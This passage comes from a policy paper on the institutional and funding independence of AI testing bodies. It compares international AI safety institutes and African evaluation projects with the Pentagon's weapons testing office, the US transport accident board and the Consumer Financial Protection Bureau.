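Kenyans may also want to study different risks. Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, argues that most international work concentrates on what powerful models can do and overlooks harms from ordinary systems. Orembo, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, gives the example of credit scoring that shuts informal workers out of loans. Studying that problem might depend more on getting a lender's records than on computing power.

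Kenya and Anthropic signed a declaration on responsible AI in September 2026. According to KBC's *Kenya, Anthropic advance responsible AI collaboration*, the declaration covers safety and evaluation and is meant to strengthen Kenya's ability to take part in testing. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, reports no accompanying funding, computing power, tools or timetable. If Anthropic does provide computing power later, Kenya's testers will depend on a company whose models they may want to test.

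### Canada, Australia and the leading institutes

In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. The others' roles varied.

| Institute | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Britain | Helped lead; ran models | Helped lead; ran models | Helped lead; ran models |
| United States | Helped lead; ran models | Commented on the hacking analysis | Did not take part |
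| Japan | No role recorded | Helped lead; ran models | Translated and annotated |
| Australia | No role recorded | Ran models | Ran models; added ways to measure results |
| France | No role recorded | Supplied a hacking benchmark | Ran models; wrote new tasks |
| South Korea | No role recorded | Translated and annotated | Ran models with varied settings |
| EU AI Office | No role recorded | Commented on the hacking analysis | Ran models |
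| Canada | No role recorded | Translated and annotated | Translated and annotated |
| Kenya | No role recorded | Annotated | Wrote new tasks; translated and annotated |

These roles show an institute's position among its partners but are not evidence of its independence from its own government. Britain's institute helped lead every exercise, yet a minister can rewrite its remit by letter.

Money does not fully explain the pattern. Canada is a high-income country, and its institute started with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). Its staff translated, annotated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi, but there is no record of them running models, and the same is true of Kenya's staff. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises without leading either. Japan ran tests in February but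 not in July, while France and South Korea ran them only in July, though the wealth of these countries changed little in those five months.

Experience may explain part of the difference. Canada launched its institute in November 2024, only about three months before the February exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) that Australia drew on outside specialists for the July tests, including the Gradient Institute and Data61, part of the national science agency. Small differences in set-up can also make results hard to compare, which is a technical reason to let one institute run most tests. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents can't show whether Canada or Kenya chose its role, and that a report may omit some of an institute's work.

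Canada has since obtained information about a company's systems by another route. In February 2026 a woman shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had earlier banned her from ChatGPT but had not alerted the police. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, met OpenAI's chief executive in March and said in April that the institute now had access to all of the company's "protocols", according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). It is unclear whether this access allowed the institute to run any models. Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* reports that the government has also promised the institute another C$50 million, partly for evaluating models.

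Australia negotiated with Anthropic, which agreed in March 2026 to share findings about new risks with the country's AI Safety Institute and to take part in joint evaluations. Both governments obtained something from a company that they had not obtained through the network, but neither arrangement appears to give the institute a legal right to access a model.

### Design without infrastructure

An African team took part as an evaluator in eight of the twelve African projects. African teams led the design of six of these evaluations but fully controlled the infrastructure in only two.

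| Who held design authority | Who held infrastructure authority | Projects | African team's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others | Others | Kenya's part in the February 2025 exercise | None |
| Shared | Others | Kenya's part in the July 2025 exercise | Minimal |
| African team | Others | AfroBench, IrokoBench, Uhura | Partial |
| African team | Shared | Lelapa AI | Partial |
| African team | African team | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |
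| African team | Nobody, since the authors ran no models | A Kenyan critique of a medical benchmark; a Rwandan-led review of AI in universities | Of the analysis only |
| Others | Others | A Georgia Tech test of medical models; a Barcelona test of ultrasound software | Not rated |

Uhura illustrates why control over a test's design alone never brought more than partial independence. For this paper, Masakhane translated two English benchmarks into six African languages and tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team published its results, but OpenAI could have ended the team's access.

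Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti both controlled the design and infrastructure of their projects, although their finances were very different. A project could therefore be highly independent on a small budget. Sunbird, in Uganda, studied how much audio a speech-recognition system needs to learn Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, and used a Hewlett Foundation grant to pay for about 20 hours on advanced processors. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding. They used their own computers and some paid cloud services, and volunteers helped label more than 115,000 tweets by sentiment.

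However, neither project needed a company's permission to test an unreleased model. Sunbird trained the speech models it evaluated, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing models. Their independence is therefore weak evidence that a government body could be independent while relying on a company for access to an unreleased model.

The paper concedes that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly built into its definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It argues that the finding about design authority comes from the cases, but its coding rules seem to settle that in advance too. They rate a team as "partial" if it designs and publishes its own work but relies on resources someone could withdraw, so Uhura could not have scored "high" however critical its results were.

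A stronger study would compare how teams behaved, checking whether those using company credits dropped planned tests, softened their conclusions or lost access after criticising a supplier. Adan and colleagues describe no case in which a company blocked a finding or withdrew credits, although public documents would rarely mention a test that a cautious team decided not to run. Their sample is small and they selected projects with good public records, so they call the result a documented pattern, not a statistical one. The joint exercises are not fully separate evidence, because Kenya's part in two of them also counts as two of the twelve African projects.

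In the Barcelona project, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans, and researchers in Spain did all the analysis on a single consumer-grade graphics card. The hospitals lacked the specialists and authority to evaluate the software, and more computing power would not have changed that.

### Credits, grants and standing budgets

Company credits let recipients use a company's products for free, up to a set value. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program* offers up to $1,000 in credits, which expire after a year and which researchers can't extend or renew. OpenAI reviews applications every three months and then takes four to six weeks to deliver the credits, so someone who just missed a deadline could wait four months or more. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, $1,000 would pay for two attempts at a hacking task if each attempt used the full 50 million tokens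 that Britain's institute has allowed.

The company also influences what researchers study. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* limits free credits to safety topics the company considers high priority and excludes unreleased models. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to try unreleased models, but its *Early Access Terms* (2024) allowed it to interrupt or cancel the service. These conditions are understandable for a gift, but a testing body that relied on such gifts would have to plan its work around the interests of the companies it was testing.

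A research grant is safer while it lasts, because the team can usually spend it on any supplier and the funder can't withdraw it arbitrarily. But specialists leave when the grant ends if nothing replaces it. IrokoBench, which tests models in 17 African languages, depended on five short-term sources of money, credits and other support.

Standing funds pay for staff and computers between projects, so a team can retest a model each time the developer updates it. None of the twelve projects had all three of a permanent team, its own computing power and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's institute has the team and the mandate, but no publicly documented computing power of its own. A company can't cut an institute's standing funds, but the ministry that provides them can.

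### Changes to future exercises

Adan and colleagues recommend that every institute in a joint exercise lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring. Each institute should receive computing power and model access directly, on written terms that last several years. It should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools it helped build. Organisers should check AI judges in each language before relying on them. Adan and colleagues also want international bodies to fund permanent African institutions, and AI companies to offer renewable multi-year access to their models, including the models' internal workings where a test requires it.

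Publication rights and reusable data would let Kenya check or challenge a joint result at little cost. Separate scoring methods for ten institutes would cost more and could make results harder to compare. Institutes can easily get direct access to models that anyone can download. For unreleased American models, each institute would need the developer's consent and perhaps the US government's consent, which even Britain briefly lost in 2026.

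Some African governments are looking for an alternative to joint tests. Omelo reports in *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* that Eswatini launched a centre for AI safety and standards in October 2026, with plans for a testing laboratory, partly to reduce dependence on outside assessments.

The network has not published another joint exercise where the recommendations could be tried. In 2026 its members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good testing practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Canadian institute wrote an accompanying paper on what evaluators should disclose, so it is helping shape testing practice even though the exercises don't record it running any models.

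## The Pentagon's weapons testing office and the US transport accident board

The AI testing bodies are too new to have much experience with unwelcome findings, but two American bodies have decades of it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an official in the Department of Defense, judges whether the weapons the department buys will work in combat. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes of aircraft, trains, ships and other vehicles. Congress has kept the Director's office inside the Department of Defense since 1983, but in 1974 it passed a law that moved the safety board out of the Department of Transportation.

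### Testing weapons inside the Pentagon

The Senate voted 91 to 5 to create the post of Director of the Pentagon's weapons testing office. A letter to the defence secretary, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), traces the vote to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and failed tests of the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun. The armed services tested their own weapons, and officers who had spent years on a weapon had good reason to want it to pass.

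The services still run the tests. If the Army develops a major new vehicle, its testers plan trials with soldiers in realistic conditions, and the Director's office approves the plan. The Director also decides how many vehicles the Army must buy for testing, under a law reproduced by CustomsMobile, a reference site. The office can send observers, and the Army must give it the results and data, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. The office then judges whether the vehicle would be effective in combat and whether troops could keep it running. As POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains, a weapon can meet its technical specifications and still be of little use in a fight.

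The department normally waits for this evaluation before full production, but the Director can't veto a purchase. If the department goes ahead early, the Director sends the report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress's defence committees afterwards. In Adan and colleagues' terms, the office has much of the design authority, while the services own most of the infrastructure. The office's legal right to the data puts it in a stronger position than British AI testers.

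The president appoints the Director with the Senate's consent, and the U.S. Code requires a civilian chosen without regard to political affiliation. The president can dismiss the Director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. Since 1994 the Director has been able to take concerns directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval. The Director also reports to Congress every year and must answer its requests for information. According to OpenJurist's *10 USC 139*, the Secretary may comment on these reports, but the statute gives the Secretary no power to approve them first.

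### The May 2025 order

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), immediately put all the office's senior civilian managers on leave and gave officials seven days to end its contractors' work. The office could request contractors again after 60 days, subject to the Deputy Secretary's review. Hegseth also put a Navy testing official, Carroll Quade, in charge. Because the previous head was only acting in the post, the president did not have to dismiss a Director and explain why to Congress.

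Counts of the staff before the order vary. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 people, 82 of them civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. Those figures come from *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. The audit's breakdown by team, however, adds up to 89 posts. All the sources report that 30 civilian posts remained after the cut. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, but the land warfare team, which had 19 posts before the order, still had five.

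Hegseth said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The first reason has some merit. Some of the office's work may have repeated that of the services' own test organisations, and a long evaluation can delay a weapon that troops need. GAO also found that the changes streamlined some processes. But the Pentagon had not given Congress any analysis to support the order by May 2026, according to the letter Warren published. The services' own testers are also a poor substitute for the office, because Congress created it out of distrust of the services' ability to judge their own weapons.

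Ken Calvert, a fellow Republican of Hegseth's who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, criticised the decision as "surprising". Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors public spending, thought it "suspicious" that the cuts came before a large rise in the defence budget, and said officials knew that the planned Golden Dome missile shield would do badly in real tests. These remarks imply that the order was meant to avoid bad news, but Murphy offered no direct evidence of that motive, and nobody has linked the cuts to a particular report.

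### Full funding with a third of the staff

Congress gives the office its own appropriation, which the president's budget must list separately. The table shows the account in millions of dollars, from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). (The Trump administration now uses that name for the Department of Defense.)

| Budget line | 2025, actual | 2026, granted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
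| Operational testing | 136.2 | 151.5 | 101.4 |
| Live-fire testing, which checks how weapons and vehicles withstand or inflict damage | 109.6 | 108.1 | 11.0 |
| Test activities and analyses | 102.9 | 76.5 | 0 |
| Total | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |

Congress gave the office $336 million for 2026, about $18 million more than the White House had requested, according to Capaccio's *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*. Press reports and Warren's letter say that the order cut the office's budget by almost 80 per cent. That may be what Hegseth wanted, but Congress did not agree to it. Negotiators from both chambers wrote of the need to prevent "catastrophic failure" and told Hegseth to explain within two months how the Pentagon would meet its testing obligations.

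Congress gave the weapons testing office only 4 per cent less for 2026 than it had spent in 2025, but the Secretary had cut about two-thirds of its authorised civilian posts and had not restored most of those posts. Congress's control over the office's funding did not protect its staff. A ring-fenced budget would not have protected them either, unless it also gave the Director control over hiring.

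Congress tried to close this gap in its defence policy law for 2026. Section 904 requires the Secretary to request "sufficient" money for the Director to carry out the job, but it lets the Secretary, who had ordered the cuts, judge what is sufficient. In April 2026 the administration requested $112.4 million for 2027, a third of the 2026 grant, and proposed cutting live-fire testing funds by 90 per cent, though some of the work may have moved to other accounts.

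A draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give the office $127.4 million, $15 million more than the request. Congress had not settled the matter by mid-November, when a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December was funding the government, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The delay probably helped the office by keeping its funding near the 2026 level.

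### What happened to test oversight

The office supervised 173 weapons programmes in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in 2024. The number had not fallen below 237 in the previous four years. Not all of that drop resulted from the order. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and that the office had decided others no longer needed its oversight. The programmes it dropped included the Army's new rifle, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*.

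Even with a shorter list of programmes, the remaining staff had more to do. Based on GAO's breakdown by team, there were about three programmes per civilian post before the order and almost six afterwards. The recovery to 45 posts brought this down to about four, if the list stayed the same length. Staff told GAO they were covering kinds of weapon they did not know well, and expertise in electronic warfare was especially short. Their superiors had also lost rank. Senior civilian deputies had previously dealt with generals and admirals on more equal terms, and had kept the office running when directors and presidents changed.

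Ending the contracts also cut the office off from test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, held the department's central store of test results. The Director still had a legal right to the results but no working way to read them. An AI testing body that keeps its results on a contractor's computers could lose access to them in the same way.

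In February 2026 the office supervised only 15 of about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track route for developing weapons, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to supervise more. Staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid combat-style tests. GAO concluded that the cuts to the office had limited the depth and breadth of oversight. Much of its evidence came from interviews with staff, who had an interest in a larger office. GAO reported an increased risk of missed defects but no confirmed case, though a smaller office would also be less likely to discover one.

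### The missing annual reports

On 30 July 2026 the office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website. Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check. The Pentagon said the decision was made by the office's Director, Amy Henninger, who had promised senators at her nomination hearing to inform the public "to the maximum extent possible". According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), the Pentagon feared that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

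That danger is plausible, since facts that are harmless separately can be revealing together. But the reports had been public for years, so any foreign government that wanted them could already have saved copies. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that opposed the 2025 cuts, has put its own copies online (POGO (2026)). The security argument is therefore stronger for future reports. Even for those, the law requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no special handling. A 2011 law also requires departments to post such reports online, according to Greg Williams, POGO's defence policy director.

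The department said authorised defence staff could still read the reports. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that Congress uses them when deciding what to fund, and that publishing them lets taxpayers see the same evidence. Warren and Donald Norcross, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, asked Hegseth to restore the reports and answer 26 questions by 26 August. Like Khanna in the dispute over the American AI center, they could not compel him to answer.

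H.R. 9363 would let the AI center's director decide what to publish, which helps only when the director wants to publish. The Pentagon's Director has stronger legal duties on publication than the bill would impose, yet the reports were still removed on the Director's own authority.

### The accident board before and after 1974

The National Transportation Safety Board opened on 1 April 1967, together with the Department of Transportation. It took over air crash investigations from an older aviation regulator. The law that created it made its judgements independent of the Secretary of Transportation, but the Board relied on the department for money and administrative support. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets aircraft safety rules, so the Board had to criticise its parent department whenever it blamed a crash on weak rules.

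Before Congress changed this arrangement, critics alleged that the Nixon White House had interfered in the Board's senior appointments and that dependence on the department exposed its staff to pressure. These allegations are weaker evidence than the conflict built into the structure, which Congress gave as its reason for the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. The Act found that no agency could do such work unless it was "totally separate and independent" from any other, and it removed the Board from the department on 1 April 1975. The European Court of Justice reasoned similarly in the Austrian data protection case.

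The history of the DC-10 airliner shows that separation from the department could not ensure that the FAA acted on the Board's findings. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario, and the crew managed to land. The Board, which was still inside the department, correctly identified the problem and published recommended changes to the door. The FAA accepted informal assurances from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974 another DC-10 lost a cargo door near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. The 1974 Act responded to that kind of failure by requiring the Secretary of Transportation to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days, but the Secretary may still reject it.

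Five members run the Board. The president nominates them for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law allows the president to dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

### Sending Congress the same budget request

When the Board sends a budget request to the president or the Office of Management and Budget, it must send a copy to Congress at the same time. No other official may require it to submit the request for approval first. The same rules cover the Board's testimony, its proposals for new laws and its comments on bills.

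This lets the Board tell Congress how much money it needs, but does not let it set its own budget. If the Board calculated that it needed $150 million and the president's budget proposed $120 million, Congress might ordinarily see only the lower figure. Under the Board's rule, Congress sees both and can ask the White House to justify the $30 million difference. Congress may still grant $120 million or less, and the Office of Management and Budget still releases the money afterwards.

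The rule also doesn't guarantee that the Board will ask for what it needs. The president chooses the Board's chair from among its members, and a chair who hopes to keep the job could ask for less. Even if the Board asked for more, Congress might not provide it, because the Board competes with roads, airports and railways for money.

Even so, a similar rule would have helped the Pentagon's testers in 2026. The president's budget listed their funding separately, so Congress could see that the administration wanted to cut it by two-thirds. But Congress had no automatic right to the Director's own estimate of what the work would cost. With that figure, lawmakers could have checked, without waiting for an audit, whether Hegseth's request was "sufficient".

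### Companies that help investigate their own accidents

The Board is small for its task, with roughly 400 staff and a budget of about $140 million in fiscal 2024. It can't employ a specialist in every engine, aircraft and signalling system, so it borrows expertise through the *party system*. After an air crash, the Board's lead investigator invites organisations whose staff or products were involved to join the investigation, typically the airline, the manufacturers of the aircraft and engines, and the pilots' union. Only the FAA has a right to take part without an invitation.

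The investigator divides the work among groups for subjects such as engines, flight operations and maintenance records. A Board employee leads each group, and the parties supply engineers or pilots. A manufacturer's engineer might explain how a valve should work, help examine the damaged one and check the group's factual notes. The parties may then submit their own account of the cause, which the Board publishes. Board staff write the analysis, and the Board's members vote on the probable cause at a public meeting.

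Several safeguards limit the parties' influence:

- Parties can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them.
- Their representatives must sign a statement accepting the Board's direction and agreeing not to use the investigation to prepare for lawsuits.
- They can't release information about the investigation without the Board's permission.
- The Board can expel a party, and it can compel companies to hand over evidence by subpoena.
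- Courts can't admit the Board's conclusions about the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

The last safeguard removes only one of a company's reasons to fight a finding. A finding against an aircraft can still lead to expensive repairs, lost sales and claims based on the same facts.

One such disagreement followed the crash of USAir Flight 427 near Pittsburgh in 1994, which killed 132 people. Boeing, which had built the aircraft, took part in the investigation as a party. It argued that the evidence did not establish a rudder fault and that the crew might have moved the rudder the wrong way. The Board concluded in 1999 that a valve had probably jammed and made the rudder move opposite to the pilots' command. The investigation took more than four years, but Boeing's participation did not give it control over the conclusion.

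### RAND's study and later changes

After struggling to investigate the 1994 crash and the 1996 explosion of TWA Flight 800, the Board asked RAND, an American research institute, to examine the party system. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000) found that parties supplied knowledge the Board could not do without. But it found an inherent conflict of interest, since a company that helps establish the facts of a crash may soon have to defend itself in court over them. RAND thought this conflict was most serious in large, complex accidents, where the potential damages are high and the Board most needs a manufacturer's engineers.

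In the TWA investigation, for example, investigators suspected that heat had made vapour in a fuel tank explosive. Boeing had studied heat in the fuel tanks of a military version of the same aircraft in 1980, but the Board did not receive that study until 1999. A company can thus weaken an investigation by failing to produce a document that nobody else knows exists. Subpoenas are of limited use because investigators need some idea of what to ask for.

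RAND recommended keeping the party system but making more use of experts with no stake in the outcome, from universities, government laboratories and NASA. It also found that the Board's investigators were overworked and needed more training. A bigger budget could therefore make the Board more independent of companies by letting it hire specialists instead of borrowing them from those companies.

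Some of this has since happened. The Board opened a training centre in 2003, and in 2017 it revised its rules to set out parties' duties more clearly across different kinds of transport. But it still relies on parties and still excludes victims' families and their lawyers from the technical work. It has responded to misconduct mainly by punishing parties. In 2014 it expelled both UPS and its pilots' union from an investigation for commenting publicly on a crash, and in 2018 it removed Tesla from another for releasing information about an accident involving the company's driver-assistance system.

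The Board treated Boeing differently in 2024, after a panel came off a 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Boeing gave journalists details of the investigation without permission. The Board cut off Boeing's access to investigative information and said it would subpoena any further records it needed, but it let the company remain a party, which kept Boeing's engineers available to the investigation. An AI testing body can't do the same if its only access comes from the company it wants to punish.

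### When superiors objected

The two bodies would have different options if the people above them disliked their findings.

| What a superior might do | Pentagon testing office | Accident board |
|---|---|---|
| Propose less money | Congress sees the administration's figure | Congress also sees the Board's own figure |
| Cut staff | The Secretary did so in 2025, despite a separate appropriation | No department can; the chair appoints staff, within the money available and government-wide hiring rules |
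| Remove the leaders | The president can, but must tell Congress why | The law requires specified grounds |
| Stop a report | The Director can still report to Congress; the public lost access in 2026 | Members vote and publish without a department's approval |
| Ignore a finding | The department can buy the weapon anyway | The Secretary of Transportation can refuse but must reply |

The protection against dismissal did not stop the White House from removing Alvin Brown, the Board's vice-chair, in May 2025, before his term ended. Brown sued, and it is up to the courts to decide how far Congress may limit such dismissals.

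The Board nevertheless continued to criticise the government. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. President Trump suggested the next day that diversity policies at the FAA might be to blame. Within six weeks of the collision, the Board reported that the FAA's own data contained more than 15,000 cases since 2021 in which helicopters and airliners had come close near the airport. It called for permanent limits on helicopter flights there, and the Secretary of Transportation accepted restrictions the same day. In January 2026, eight months after Brown's removal, the remaining members concluded that the FAA had placed a helicopter route too close to a runway's approach path and had failed to act on the warnings in its data.

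## The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau oversees American companies that offer mortgages, student loans and similar products. It examines these companies, writes binding rules and sues those that break the law. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. Congress votes money every year for the Pentagon's weapons testers and the accident board, but it gave the Bureau a claim on the earnings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Although the Bureau is a regulator, whose unwelcome findings take the form of examinations and lawsuits, its recent history is the best available test of funding that bypasses the yearly budget.

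### How the director draws money

Each quarter the director decides how much money is "reasonably necessary" for the Bureau's work and requests it in writing from the Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve must transfer that sum from its "combined earnings", under the statute quoted in The MortgagePoint's *Vought Requests $145M in Federal Reserve Funding for CFPB* (2026). It can't refuse a request it considers too large, as long as the year's total stays under a legal cap. The Bureau can keep what it doesn't spend. The Dodd-Frank Act also exempts the money from review by Congress's appropriations committees and from apportionment by the Office of Management and Budget. Up to the cap, the director therefore controls how much the Bureau receives and when it can spend it.

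The cap was originally 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Congress lowered it to 6.5 per cent in July 2025. For fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the cap was $466.8 million, according to Mondaq's *Fed Transfers Funds To CFPB For Agency Operations*. At 12 per cent of the same base, it would have been about $862 million, roughly $395 million more.

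The director requested nothing for the first quarter of that year, $145 million for the second and $75.8 million for the third. These requests totalled $220.8 million, or 47 per cent of the cap, which left $246 million available for the last quarter. The director, rather than the cap, therefore limited the Bureau's income in those nine months.

### Why Congress chose this design

In 2010 the Senate Banking Committee wrote that a financial regulator could not operate independently without secure funding outside the appropriations process. It gave the example of the office that had supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant mortgage companies that collapsed in 2008. That office needed an annual appropriation, which exposed it to repeated pressure from Congress. Other American bank regulators already funded themselves through fees or their own earnings.

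The Bureau is protected mainly because its funding continues if Congress does nothing, whereas an agency with a yearly appropriation runs out of money unless Congress votes for more. To cut the Bureau's funding, its opponents must pass a new law through both chambers and get the president to sign it. A bank that dislikes an investigation therefore can't get next year's budget cut just by persuading a few members of an appropriations subcommittee.

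Opponents called the Bureau unaccountable for the same reason. One official, who originally had a five-year term and protection from dismissal, could decide how many hundreds of millions of dollars to take and which companies to pursue with the money. If voters objected, their representatives could not respond through an annual budget vote.

### The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling

Trade groups for payday lenders, which offer small, expensive short-term loans, took this objection to court when they challenged one of the Bureau's rules. They argued that the Bureau's funding did not meet the constitutional requirement for an appropriation, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2022.

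The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Writing for the majority, Justice Clarence Thomas defined an appropriation as a law that authorises spending from a specified source of public money for designated purposes. The Dodd-Frank Act names the source and the purposes, so it qualifies. Nothing in the Constitution requires a yearly vote or an exact sum. Thomas pointed out that the earliest Congresses let customs officers and the Post Office spend money they had collected.

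Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, argued in dissent that the majority's test was so easy to pass that Congress could give away its control over public money. He thought the clause existed to make the executive keep asking the legislature for funds. In his view, no earlier agency had combined so many ways of avoiding that requirement: an indefinite right to draw money, a director who chose the amount, another agency as the source, and permission to keep and invest the surplus.

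Later events have supported part of each opinion. Congress nearly halved the cap a year later, so it still had control of the money. But Alito was right that the design gives one official unusual power over the Bureau's budget, although he worried that a director would take too much money and the next director took none.

### A director who asked for nothing

President Trump dismissed the Bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, in early February 2025. Russell Vought, who also ran the Office of Management and Budget, soon became acting director and held both posts until August 2026, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Paoletta steps into temporary role of acting CFPB director* (2026). Congress had deliberately kept the Bureau's money out of the budget office's control, but Vought could now decide how much the Bureau would request without any change to the funding law.

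Vought told the Federal Reserve that the Bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it held more than $700 million. That was a defensible reason for skipping one request, but he made none for 11 months. Meanwhile, the Bureau's leadership issued stop-work orders, closed examinations and terminated employees, contracts and enforcement cases, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). A shortage of money can't explain most of this, since the Bureau had hundreds of millions of dollars when the first stop-work orders were issued.

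The administration had other reasons. The Bureau's chief legal officer said its leaders were working out how to perform its duties "as a smaller, more efficient operation", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026). Senior officials also accused the Bureau of politicised enforcement, which its supporters and staff denied. Vought's aims went beyond efficiency. He publicly predicted that the Bureau could close within months, and in July 2026 he told a House panel it shouldn't "exist in its current form", according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*.

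### Did the Federal Reserve have any earnings?

By late 2025 the Bureau's savings were running low, and the administration argued that the law prevented it from asking for more. The Federal Reserve had been losing money since September 2022, and the Justice Department advised that "combined earnings" meant profits, so there was nothing from which to pay the Bureau. For example, a bank that receives $100 in interest and pays out $110 has revenue of $100 but a loss of $10. It can still make a transfer only if "earnings" means revenue rather than profit.

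Judge Amy Berman Jackson, who had already blocked mass dismissals at the Bureau, ruled on 30 December 2025 that the word meant revenue and that the losses were irrelevant. She wrote that ending the funding "would be tantamount to closing what is left of the Bureau". In *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong*, Kaplinsky (2026) argued that her reading ignored established accounting principles and created a constitutional problem, and that the Bureau could ask Congress for an appropriation if it needed more money. His reading of the word is reasonable in isolation, but the Federal Reserve kept funding the Bureau for more than two years after its own losses began, and it would be odd for Congress to create a permanent regulator that had to shut whenever the central bank made a loss.

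Vought requested $145 million on 9 January 2026 but said he disagreed with the order. The Bureau was perhaps only weeks from insolvency, according to Reuters' *Court Orders Trump Admin to Fund CFPB Watchdog* (2026). Vought may have had a practical reason for not appealing. Kaplinsky (2026), in *CFPB Does An About-face On Its Funding From Fed*, conjectured that the Federal Reserve might have returned to profit in late 2025, which would have made the argument pointless.

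In the spring Vought requested another $75.8 million and told the Federal Reserve's chair that he was doing so because of Jackson's injunction. *Vought Requests $75.8 Million For CFPB For 3rd Quarter Of Fiscal Year* (Kaplinsky, 2026) reports that the figure did not reflect what he believed the Bureau needed. But in court the government claimed that the same injunction required the Bureau to keep its funding at about $677.5 million a year, more than $200 million above the new cap.

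Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia had also sued over the funding in December 2025. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that the attempt to halt the funding had been unlawful and unconstitutional, and two other judges had reached similar decisions (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). The law now favours the Bureau, but the Bureau waited most of a year for the first payment, and a body with smaller savings would have closed before the judge ruled.

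### What Congress did and what the Bureau's head did

The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the lower cap was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the broad tax and spending law of July 2025. The cut came from different people than the stop-work orders and planned dismissals and had different effects, though press accounts often mention them together.

| Who acted | What they did | Effect by late 2026 |
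|---|---|---|
| Congress | Lowered the cap from 12 to 6.5 per cent | A lower maximum for every later director, until a new law changes it |
| The acting director | Requested no money for 11 months | Near-insolvency, until a court intervened |
| The acting director | Stopped work, closed examinations and dropped cases | Far less oversight of financial companies |
| The acting director | Planned to dismiss most of the staff | Many departures, with the mass dismissals held up in court |
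| Federal judges | Blocked the dismissals and rejected the funding argument | A Bureau that still exists but does much less |

Congress's cut has had little effect so far because Vought asked for less than the cap allowed, but it would restrict a successor who wanted to rebuild the Bureau. In the last three months of 2024, under Chopra, the Bureau drew $248.9 million, which is more than half of the current yearly cap.

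The acting director's decisions immediately reduced the Bureau's supervision and enforcement. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, found that the Bureau had closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations and dismissed or withdrawn 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. It had started one new case since adopting its new priorities, compared with between 8 and 56 a year previously. That case concerned Synapse, a financial technology company that had failed to account for at least $60 million of customers' deposits. The Bureau fined Synapse $1, according to Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*.

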